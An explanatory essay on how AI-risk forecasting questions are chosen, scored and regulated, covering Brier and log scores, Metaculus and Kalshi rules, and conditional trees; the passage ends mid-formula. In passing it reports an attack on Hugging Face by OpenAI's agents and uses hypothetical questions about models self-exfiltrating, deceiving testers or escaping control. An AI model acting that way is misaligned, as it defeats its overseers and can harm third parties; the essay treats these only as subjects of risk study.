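# How AI-risk forecasting chooses its questions, and what it leaves unasked

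## How a forecasting system works and where it can miss an event

In this field, forecasting means estimating the probability that an event will happen by a given date, then checking the estimate once the date has passed. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, divide the process into three steps: someone defines a question with clear resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the answer), forecasters submit numerical estimates, and an evaluator works out whose estimate was closest. Elections are the classic case because they have a set date and an official count.

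Much of the method's reputation comes from a four-year tournament on geopolitical and economic questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers and put the 2% who did consistently best into teams. The teams won easily, even against the intelligence services' own analysts. Their members became known as superforecasters, a word that now covers any generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Public websites have since taken up the practice. Metaculus collects and scores predictions. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people bet money on outcomes and the price serves as a probability.

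Forecasting is attractive for AI risk because it can give early warning. A government that expects a dangerous capability next year can start preparing this year. But a forecasting system can only warn of an event if someone has thought of a question that covers it.

### One question from worry to answer

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for judging whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Under these rules, OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would keep developing one only if it scored "high" or below. Cybersecurity was one of the categories, so people had already completed the first stage by noticing that a model might become good at hacking.

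A forecaster can't be right or wrong about "Models might become good at hacking," though, because it has no deadline and two people could argue for years over whether it had come true. Turning a vague concern into a question with resolution criteria is called operationalization, and in this case it happened about a year later. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey they built to track markers of AI progress through 2025. They built it amid much argument over whether that progress was stalling, and 421 people answered it. One of their measures was OpenAI's own scorecard. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that they used the "pre-mitigation" scores, meaning the risk level before OpenAI adds safeguards.

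The survey's organisers also put their questions on the public platform Metaculus. One of them, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, is about whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation score of Medium or higher on Cybersecurity" by the end of 2025. The worry was about hacking, but the question covers only what one company will publish on one scorecard. A rival's model reaching the same level first would not have counted. The advantage of the narrower question is that anyone can check the answer.

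People then submit their forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus combines these by taking roughly the median, with more weight on recent ones. In February 2025, three forecasters on the platform put the chance at 60%. A question with the same wording also ran in a separate Metaculus group for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, where ten forecasters later put it at 90%.

Language models can also do this job, and they receive the question already written. The standard prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots contains the question's title, some background, the resolution criteria and a summary of recent news. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes before it gives a probability. The prompt also recommends giving extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time".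 This is sound advice for most subjects, but it is debatable for AI.

Next, somebody has to tell a person who can act on the forecast. Dardaman and Gupta leave this stage out of their three steps, but they do ask why policymakers have not taken up forecasting. They answer that established experts gain little from making public claims that could turn out false, while the best forecasters are mostly unknown and have no organisation behind them. Three years later, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still describes politicians as hard to convince. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. However, the forecasting company Mantic has done work for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups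 are betting on AI to predict the future*.

The last stage is resolution. Someone compares the criteria with what happened and records the answer, which in this case was Yes.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no question with forecast $p$ and outcome $o$ (1 for Yes, 0 for No) it is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

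Lower is better. On the cybersecurity question the 60% forecast scores $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$ and the 90% forecast scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$. Had the answer been No, they would have scored 0.36 and 0.81, so the bolder forecast would have cost more than twice as much. A forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. (None of this shows that the Harvard group was the better one. Its 90% dates from later in the year, and one question says almost nothing about skill.)

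Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Suppose she believes the chance is 60%. If she reports 60%, her expected score is $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$, which is worse.

Some results now use a scale that is easier to read. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, which converts the Brier score to a percentage, where 50% is equivalent to guessing at coin-flip odds and 100% is perfect foresight. The conversion doesn't change any rankings.

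To compare forecasters, an evaluator averages the scores over all the questions that have resolved:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

$N$ is the number of questions, so a disaster that no question covered adds no term to the sum. A forecaster could in principle have a perfect average for a year in which every important development surprised her.

### Four ways to miss an event

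A forecasting system can miss an unknown unknown, a development that nobody involved had described in advance. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a continuing process to find and analyse "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". That is sensible, but a risk identified as it emerges is identified rather late for a forecast. The newsletter writer Zvi argues in *AI #197* that AI will keep gaining capabilities in ways people had not considered, and that anyone who treats a list of what AI will do as complete "is reasoning from a bad premise".

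**Someone described it, but no question was open.** This is an unasked development. Someone wrote about it, perhaps in a paper or a blog post, but nobody turned it into a question that could be forecast. Astral Codex Ten complains that the prediction markets and Metaculus have only "a small sample of general-interest questions". Sets of questions also reflect what their makers expect to happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the 2025 survey helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which the automation of AI research sets off a surge in capabilities and a range of dangers follows. That may well be the right thing to watch, but a danger that arises some other way could still have no question about it, however well someone had described it.

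**A question was open, but its criteria did not fit what happened.** On 4 December 2024, Metaculus opened a companion to the cybersecurity question, about a score of "High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard's rules with a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. On 8 July, the forecast on the question was 40%, based on nine forecasters. That same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and rated it "high" for bioweapons risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

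It is unclear whether a "high" for bioweapons under the new rules counts as a pre-mitigation "High" on CBRN under the old ones, so the 40% forecast could have three different outcomes for the same model and the same danger. A generous reader would answer Yes, giving the forecast a score of 0.36, while a strict reader could answer No, giving it 0.16. A platform might also annul the question, which means cancelling it as ambiguous, and the forecast would then receive no score.

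**A forecasting system can ask the right question and still miss the event, because the forecast is wrong or ignored.** Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and it counts this forecast as a failure. A 5% forecast that comes true scores about 0.90, close to the worst possible score. But events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty, so a single case can't show that the forecasters were careless.

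Neglect looks different. In July 2025 Metaculus opened a question on when OpenAI would first report that a system had reached each of the top two levels of cyber risk. By October it had one forecaster, who expected "High" on 20 April 2026 and "Critical" on 23 April 2027. There was soon good reason to look again. In December Axios reported that OpenAI's models had gone from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November, and that OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach "High". Then, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. That was more than eight months before the lone forecaster's date. ("Cannot rule out" is weaker than "has achieved", so the August announcement alone might not have settled the question.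 Real cases don't always stay in one box.)

Accuracy scores measure only this last kind of miss, and only part of it, because they register a wrong forecast but give an excellent score to a correct one that everyone ignored. When a question's criteria don't fit the event, the scores can also reward the wrong forecasters. On a strict reading of the CBRN question, the best scores go to those who were most confident that nothing would happen. Finding out which kind of miss lay behind a real surprise, such as the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, requires going back through old documents and lists of questions, because Brier scores don't show it.

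### Coverage times detection

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Coverage is the share of the developments that matter for which a relevant question was open beforehand. Let detection be the share of those covered developments for which the forecast was high enough, and early enough, to count as a warning. Then

$$\text{share of events with a warning} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection}$$

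An event counts as uncovered here if nobody imagined it, nobody asked about it, or the question about it had the wrong criteria. Wrong forecasts lower detection rather than coverage.

If a system's questions cover 40% of events and its forecasters detect 80% of those, the system warns of $0.4 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of events. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Better forecasters who raise detection to 90% would raise the share to 36%. Better questions that raise coverage to 60%, with the same forecasters as at first, would raise it to 48%. Perfect forecasters working from the original questions would warn of only 40% of events.

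Raising coverage from 40% to 60% is a twenty-point change, while raising detection from 80% to 90% is a ten-point change, so it is fairer to compare the gain per point. Starting from 40% coverage and 80% detection, each extra point of coverage adds 0.8 of a point to the total, and each extra point of detection adds 0.4. In general, the weaker factor is the better one to improve. With 90% coverage and 50% detection, the money should go to forecasters instead.

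The new questions will probably be harder, since people have presumably already asked about the obvious dangers and forecasters may do badly on the strange ones. This weakens the case for adding questions, but less than one might expect. If forecasters caught only half of the newly covered events, the total share caught would be $0.32 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 42\%$. Having better forecasters would catch more events than adding questions only if forecasters caught fewer than one in five of the newly covered events.

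The formula also leaves out false alarms, which is a more serious gap. A system that gave 90% on every question would score very high on detection but be useless. The Brier score penalizes such forecasts, which is a good reason to keep it. Adding a point of coverage may also cost more than adding a point of detection, depending on the price of forecasts, which has recently fallen sharply.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

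The best AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. In the most recent head-to-head comparison, from Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

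A second line of evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the humans. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute admits that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally operate. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair. It also argued that Metaculus' professionals still led the bots by a large margin, but the results of the 2026 seasons no longer support this.

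AI is an exception. Astral Codex Ten observes that forecasters of both sorts have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because their usual method of starting from historical base rates and adjusting a little works poorly for AI. So detection on questions about AI risk is probably worse than the tournament results suggest, and better forecasts would still help.

The drop in cost is harder to dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In an earlier post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog's author tried a system from FutureSearch and got an answer in about five minutes. At the old price, budgets kept the list of questions short, and questions were often left out because nobody could afford them. That is becoming less of a reason to leave a question out. Spending the savings on more forecasters for the same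 questions doesn't help much. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the best ten bots did, trailing by about 12 points.

Good questions for the system are still scarce. The blog's author wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project would end respiratory infections. Because forecasters need very precise questions, he instead asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system estimated 7%, partly because the United States has no routine, population-wide count of colds, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. Models can now write questions too, but here a person chose the threshold and the date, and a more accurate forecaster would have lacked the same data.

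## Who chooses the questions, and what their rules exclude

The blogger who asked about colds picked the threshold and the date himself, but most people who read a forecast had no say in the question. Someone at a website, betting exchange, consultancy or research institute chose it, and that person had to follow rules and usually had to satisfy someone else.

### Open platforms

Anyone can propose a question to Metaculus. Under the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, volunteers called Community Moderators read each proposal and either accept it or send it back with comments, typically within a week or two. The site's community elects these moderators, but only administrators can decide the answers to questions.

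Metaculus lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects, along with anything ten or more years away, which on paper makes it about the best place for a question about AI risk. But its administrators reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think it important enough to justify the work. They could look up a benchmark score in that time, but would probably need longer to decide whether an AI system caused a power cut or merely happened to be running at the time. Questions about causes, which are often the ones a government would care about, depend on the administrators making an exception.

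The rules on content also matter more for AI than for most subjects. Metaculus says a question should normally stay off the site if someone who wanted to change the answer would have to do something illegal or harmful. It also avoids questions that could spread dangerous information, such as a software vulnerability or a way to build a bioweapon. A question on whether terrorists will use a chatbot to make a pathogen could break both rules. Moderators can make an exception for a harmful act of wide public interest, and in its moderator checklist Metaculus asks for two reviewers on any highly controversial topic. These rules apply to private questions too.

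Metaculus also tries to avoid questions where the published forecast could do harm by changing the outcome. This is slightly awkward for early warning, since a warning is meant to change the outcome. For example, a 30% forecast of a disaster might lead a government to prevent it. The rule needn't exclude such a question, because it covers only harmful effects, but a moderator has to distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones.

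Forecasters on Metaculus compete for rankings and, in tournaments, for prizes, but people who write good questions mostly get only thanks. One exception is the yearly contest that Metaculus runs with the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* promised the ten best contributors of questions for 2026 between $150 and $700 each. Outside institutions can also shape the list of questions. *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament* invites people to forecast in support of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with questions such as whether a Chinese firm will order a large number of domestic AI chips. This arrangement gives the institute questions it can use, but does nothing to add questions about dangers outside its research programme.

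On Manifold, where people bet with play money, anyone can open a question without approval, and the person who opened it normally also decides the answer. This lets in many badly specified questions, but also strange ones that are worth having because they broaden coverage. The drawback is that everyone who bet has to rely on the judgment and continued attention of one stranger to resolve the question.

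### Exchanges

Listing a contract on Kalshi typically takes two employees. One fills in a template from a library of more than 500 and the other reviews it, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The contract then waits an hour or two before trading opens, and users can earn a bounty for finding flaws in it. An AI agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, checks the draft for ambiguous wording. Kalshi also uses it to analyse news coverage and competitors' listings and to recommend where to focus new contracts.

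An exchange does not need government approval before it lists a contract. *Not So Fast: The CFTC Puts Its Stay Authority To Work* (Katten, 2026) explains that the exchange can instead certify to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC can suspend the listing if it suspects a false certification. In late October 2026 it did so at two exchanges, over bets on statistics within basketball games and on rare final scores in American football. It wanted one of the exchanges to be more specific about the commercial purpose of its contracts, which is about the closest the CFTC comes under this procedure to considering whether an answer is worth knowing.

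Polymarket's staff also choose what to list, with suggestions from users. When people dispute an answer, holders of a crypto token vote on it.

Exchanges depend on trading, so they may list what people like to bet on and neglect what matters. The trading figures fit this. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) found that sport had made up 80% of the money traded on Kalshi since July 2024, and 39% on Polymarket. With politics and cryptocurrency added, the shares were 91% and 90%. The imbalance has probably grown since then. According to Pew's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), monthly trading on the two exchanges rose from $26 billion to $53 billion, mostly because of sport, during a football World Cup. *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker,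 2026) attributes 61% of Kalshi's trading on one September weekend to combination bets, which pay only if several things all happen.

However, the amount of money traded on a subject doesn't show how many questions are asked about it. Sport could come to dominate trading on an exchange without displacing any contracts about AI. Pew Research Center's monthly data suggest that something like this happened on Kalshi in 2025. Between May and November, trading on sport rose about tenfold. Trading on everything outside sport, politics and cryptocurrency fell from 15% of the total to 3%, but its dollar value nearly doubled, from $102 million to $190 million.

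A proper test would count the open contracts about AI risk by topic and compare them with what experts consider important. Pew's categories are too broad for this, because they put AI under "other" with the weather and bets on which words a public figure will use in a speech. Researchers have measured a gap in topics between forecasting platforms and experts, but no such count for Kalshi or Polymarket seems to be public. The exchanges clearly earn their trading revenue from other topics, and it is plausible but untested that this leaves them short of valuable questions.

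Writing a contract can't be much of an obstacle if two people can do it from a template. Finding traders is harder, and a contract's price is unreliable if nobody trades it. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, written by a forecaster from the risk-monitoring group Sentinel, raises the idea of subsidizing trading by putting 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. (Liquidity is money available to take the other side of a bet, which makes it worthwhile for informed people to trade.) The author thinks there are more efficient ways to spend $100 million on forecasting. He also warns that people could use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions or picking forecasters who already agree with them. Whoever paid for a subsidy would have the chance to ask leading questions.

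The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* reports that Kalshi is instead developing contracts for funds and companies that want protection against losses. A company that stood to lose money from an AI accident might want one, so the profit motive could eventually produce some useful questions about AI risk. But it wouldn't produce a useful question about extinction. A reader of the Polymarket proposal asks why anyone would put real money on a position they "literally cannot win", because if they are right there will be no exchange to pay them and nobody to spend the money. The price of such a contract would therefore be too low, and a poor measure of the danger.

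### War, terrorism and assassination

American exchanges also face legal limits on what they can ask. Congress allowed the CFTC to bar event contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, if the commission finds them contrary to the public interest. Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) contrasts the statute, under which the commission "may determine" that such a contract is against the public interest, with the commission's 2011 regulation, under which an exchange "shall not list" one. The law firm Cahill adds that the regulation left the five categories undefined, and that nearly every effort to apply it has led to a dispute.

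In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a revision in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and it approved the final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). According to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026), the commission first asks whether a contract depends on an event, then whether the event involves one of the listed activities, and finally whether trading in the contract would be contrary to the public interest. It can prohibit the contract only if all three answers are yes.

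Under the final rule, a review lasts 90 days unless the exchange requests or agrees to an extension, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). If the commission has issued no order by the end of the review, the contract can stay. The rule bans no contract automatically, but the commission expects to reject the overwhelming majority of those that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

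In *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, Holman gives two decent reasons for being strict: officials with inside information could exploit the market, and people could manipulate events to enrich themselves. For example, someone who could make $10 million from an assassination would have a financial incentive to arrange one.

The rule shouldn't affect contracts on an AI benchmark score or an AI company's safety rating. It would almost certainly exclude a contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, or on a war that autonomous weapons start by accident. Contracts on cyberattacks fall in between. Breaking into a network is a crime, so a contract on whether hackers will use AI to do a billion dollars of damage probably counts as involving unlawful activity. The commission could then review it without the strong presumption it applies to contracts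 on war. It would weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, which might be considerable, against the risk of manipulation and of trading on confidential information, since employees of AI companies would know things about such attacks that other traders don't.

A regulated exchange is therefore likely to have more questions about the steps towards an AI disaster than about the disaster itself. This matters less because the limits apply only to exchanges under the CFTC, which don't include Metaculus or Polymarket's international site. Pew Research Center found that the international site handled $9 billion of trading in April 2026, against $1.3 billion on Polymarket's American exchange. On Metaculus, nobody has much incentive to cause a war for the sake of a forecast, because there are no large sums at stake, but its own rule on harmful acts also tends to discourage such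 questions.

### Commissioned forecasts and research panels

Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock and Mellers' tournament team, works for paying clients. Its staff help each client turn a concern into forecasting questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, at the policy research organisation RAND, does similar work on subjects of interest to the US government. Its staff break a broad policy concern into narrower questions and put those to a crowd of forecasters.

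This arrangement solves one problem that the public platforms have, because somebody wants the answer before anyone writes the question, and that person may have a budget and a decision to make. But nobody writes a question about a danger that worries no client. Clients also tend to ask about their own responsibilities, so two government departments could easily both fail to ask about a danger that falls between them.

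Research panels depend less on customers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of global catastrophes and human extinction, some by dates as late as 2100. The organisers chose the main questions and rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Researchers also write the questions for the institute's current Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a standing group of experts about AI. They can ask whether AI will kill everyone without needing traders or a client to take an interest in the question. But a few researchers' ideas of what matters determine most of the list.

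### Clear answers, public evidence and short deadlines

Nearly all of these organisations want to know in advance how they will settle a question. Metaculus asks question writers to apply Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether it came true. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that fails. Many researchers would put that question near the centre of the subject, and Metaculus agrees that the answer would be great to know. But the clairvoyant would have to ask what a goal is, and how to tell one that the creators supplied from one that they didn't.

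Metaculus recommends replacing a vague question with several specific ones. If the vague question is whether AI will acquire its own goals, one replacement might be whether a company will report by a given date that one of its models copied itself to an outside server without instructions. People can check the answers to such specific questions, but each question leaves out part of the original worry. In this example, a model could acquire its own goals without ever copying itself.

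Precision brings new errors. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common failures. For example, if a question meant to test whether AI can do research is about whether an AI will write a paper that a leading conference accepts, someone could submit a thousand machine-written papers and get one through by luck. In January 2026 Kalshi had a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as No.

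Metaculus' checklist discourages questions about what someone will say, unless the words are a formal or well-defined term. People under pressure choose vague language, and forecasters then disagree about whether it counts. This matters for AI because so much of the evidence consists of what companies say. A question on whether OpenAI will rate a model "High" passes because "High" is a defined level, but the more important question of whether OpenAI will admit to losing control of a model would probably fail.

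Strict criteria make it possible to tell whose forecasts were right. Suppose ten people give an average probability of 70% to "AI will cause serious harm in the next few years". If one of them is thinking of job losses and another of a pandemic, the average isn't a forecast of any particular event. When the years are up, those who said 90% can point to a lawsuit, and those who said 20% can point out that humanity has survived. Nobody learns whose judgment to trust next time. Forecasting gained its reputation by making such excuses difficult, which it can't do without strict criteria.

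A possible compromise is to keep the broad question and name a panel of judges to resolve it. This works if forecasters trust the panel. They also have to predict how the judges will rule, which adds some noise, but that is probably a smaller problem than never asking the question.

The demand for public evidence also excludes some questions. Metaculus prefers numbers that a reliable source publishes regularly, which suits chip exports better than events inside a laboratory. A question about whether a model will deceive its testers by December could resolve No because no model did, or because one did and the company didn't disclose it. A forecaster who correctly predicted the deception but wrongly expected it to become public would get a bad score. By default, Metaculus treats a question as being about the true answer rather than what the named source says, but this helps only if the truth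 becomes public.

Deadlines come next. Astral Codex Ten wants questions that people can settle by the end of the year, because a contest needs a winner. Exchanges have a stronger reason, which is that a bet ties up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain disaster hasn't happened in ten years' time, and a trader is completely sure that it won't happen. If she can get 4% a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth only

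$$\frac{1}{1.04^{10}} \approx 0.68$$

to her today, so she won't pay more than 68 cents. The market could go on showing a 32% chance of disaster without anyone finding it profitable to correct. An exchange can soften this by paying interest on the stakes. Metaculus doesn't have the problem, since nobody there has money tied up, but its forecasters still have to wait ten years to find out whether they were any good.

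Audience interest is a weak filter on Metaculus, where a public question must interest at least some other users, and a much stronger one on an exchange, for the reasons already given. One more filter applies even when everyone agrees that a question is clear and important.

### Why scoring discourages rare events

Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 0.5%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. She has understated the danger by a factor of five. For a true chance $p$ and a forecast $q$, the expected Brier score is

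$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Nobody can avoid the $p(1-p)$, which reflects the uncertainty of the event. The $(q-p)^2$ is what she pays for being wrong, and here it comes to

$$(0.001 - 0.005)^2 = 0.000016$$

If she had made the same fivefold mistake about an even chance, saying 10% instead of 50%, her penalty would have been 0.16, ten thousand times as large.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but it gives a forecaster almost no reason to research very unlikely events. If an afternoon of research moves her forecast from 0.1% to the correct 0.5%, her expected score improves by 0.000016. If she uses the afternoon to move an election forecast from 50% to a correct 60%, it improves by 0.01, which is 625 times as much, so a forecaster who wants to win will study the election.

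A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true probability is 0.5% will also probably outscore one who says 0.5%, because the lower forecast scores slightly better whenever the disaster doesn't happen. Across 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 61% chance that none of the disasters happens and the less accurate forecaster comes out ahead. The more accurate forecaster needs about 139 questions to have an even chance of winning, and no tournament has 139 independent AI catastrophes to ask about.

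Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Zero is perfect, and lower is worse. Anyone who calls an event impossible gets minus infinity if it occurs and can never recover, whereas the worst possible Brier score is survivable. The expected cost of saying 0.1% instead of 0.5% is

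$$0.005\ln\frac{0.005}{0.001} + 0.995\ln\frac{0.995}{0.999} \approx 0.0041$$

and the cost of saying 10% instead of 50% is about 0.51. The mistake about the rare event now costs 126 times less than the mistake about the even chance, rather than ten thousand times less. That is a big improvement. However, it does nothing about luck. If none of the 100 disasters happens, the person who said 0.1% still wins, so the odds of 61% don't change at all.

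Some scholars would penalize forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, because underestimating it is so much worse. Karger and colleagues object that forecasters would start reporting numbers they didn't believe, and readers would stop trusting the forecasts. They argue that if a government should fear one error more than the other, it should apply that preference after it receives an honest forecast. This seems only partly right to me, because it keeps the forecast honest but leaves forecasters with as little reason as before to research the rare event.

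Question setters have their own reason to avoid rare events. If the purpose of a tournament is to find out who forecasts well, a question on which everyone says less than 1% separates nobody, and automated question writers often filter for difficulty too. The numbers themselves are also shaky. Karger and colleagues note that people give too much weight to a tiny probability once somebody asks about it, and otherwise tend to ignore it. They advise against questions at the far extreme even as warning signs. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would transform anyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people in the South China Sea would change the estimate far less, but at 1% to 10% they are likely enough to be worth watching. (Nassim Taleb objects to yes-or-no questions about extreme events in general, because so much depends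 on how large the event is.)

### Rigour against relevance

All these filters favour questions that are easy to score. Tetlock, who did much to make forecasting rigorous, describes a trade-off with his co-authors. The questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act. Questions that resolve quickly can be scored rigorously, but their connection to the distant danger is debatable. Critics have called the early tournaments games of trivial pursuit, and Tetlock partly agrees.

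Karger and colleagues want a mix of questions with different weaknesses. Some would be about nearer events that experts consider early signs of a distant outcome. In 2015, for example, experts nominated three warning signs for a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. The organisers asked for signs that were closely correlated with the outcome but not with each other, so that each would add information.

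They propose reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle in time. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. On a question about extinction from AI by 2100, the teams would get their scores within days instead of waiting until 2100, when nobody would be alive to receive them if extinction had occurred. Neither team knows what the other will say, so each team's best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer and assume that the other is doing the same. In an earlier experiment, people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events directly.

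But that experiment was about the short run. Over 80 years, two teams with the same misconception would agree with each other and score well. The paper acknowledges that agreement doesn't guarantee truth, and calls reciprocal scoring a silver standard, to be used alongside the gold standard of checking forecasts against events.

Choosing the warning signs would be a problem even if scoring were perfect. Karger and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to ensure that the experts who pick them "from the vast universe of possibilities" are doing a good job. They therefore want tournaments to treat asking questions as a separate skill and to reward "super-question-generators" with recognition or money, much as earlier tournaments rewarded superforecasters. The best question writers may not be the best forecasters, since Karger and colleagues expect generalists to forecast better than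 specialists but suspect that specialists would be better at finding the warning signs.

Karger and colleagues guess that better questions would increase the benefit of a forecasting programme by 10%, and that better forecasts would increase it by 30%. These figures are guesswork, as they acknowledge. Astral Codex Ten's prizes of up to $700 for questions are a small step in the direction they wanted, but the contest needs its answers by December, so it can't reward a good question about 2040.

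It is also unclear how a judge would recognise a super-question-generator. The proposed method is again reciprocal scoring, in which each team predicts which questions the other will find informative. That should filter out merely eccentric questions. But it rewards people for asking what other good forecasters already think is worth asking, so someone who has noticed a danger that nobody else takes seriously would score poorly.

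## Ranking questions by how much their answers would teach

Rewarding good question writers requires a way to recognise a good warning sign before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute tested one such method in 2022 and 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Karger and Tetlock, 2024) describes the method and the results.

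The distant outcome, called the ultimate question, was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with a fall in the world's population below 5,000 counting as extinction. The nearer warning signs were called indicators. A forecaster can already say how far each indicator would move her estimate of the ultimate question.

### From interviews to 75 questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters and 21 were experts, most of whom worked on AI risk. The interviewer asked for the person's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, and then asked what could happen by about 2030 that would raise that estimate most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely. After some brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best candidate and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer then asked for a further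 event on the same path by a later date such as 2050, and usually for a third by about 2070.

The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens and gives a probability of extinction for each branch. Interviewees knew they would get $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

A team of eight later wrote the resolution criteria, a task few of the experts had much practice in. For example, one expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locks large numbers of people out of some important part of administrative life, perhaps by blacklisting them. The team turned this into a question that resolves Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have done at least one of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year.

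The writers also adjusted thresholds and dropped conditions when a question looked almost certain to resolve one way. In their notes, the researchers complain that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events instead of duller, more likely ones. That is a problem for a study with a 10% rule, but less clearly a fault in a warning system, because the next surprise may well be among the improbable ideas that the rule discouraged.

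### The value of information

The measure that McCaslin and colleagues use to rank questions is the value of information, or VOI: how much a forecaster expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer to a nearer one. Let $U$ be the event that the ultimate question resolves Yes, and $c$ the event that the indicator happens. A forecaster supplies three numbers:

- $P(U)$, her present probability of $U$
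- $P(c)$, her probability that the indicator will happen
- $P(U|c)$, the probability she would give to $U$ if she learned that the indicator had happened

Her probability of $U$ if the indicator does not happen follows from these:

$$P(U|\text{not } c) = \frac{P(U) - P(c)\,P(U|c)}{1 - P(c)}$$

The VOI is then

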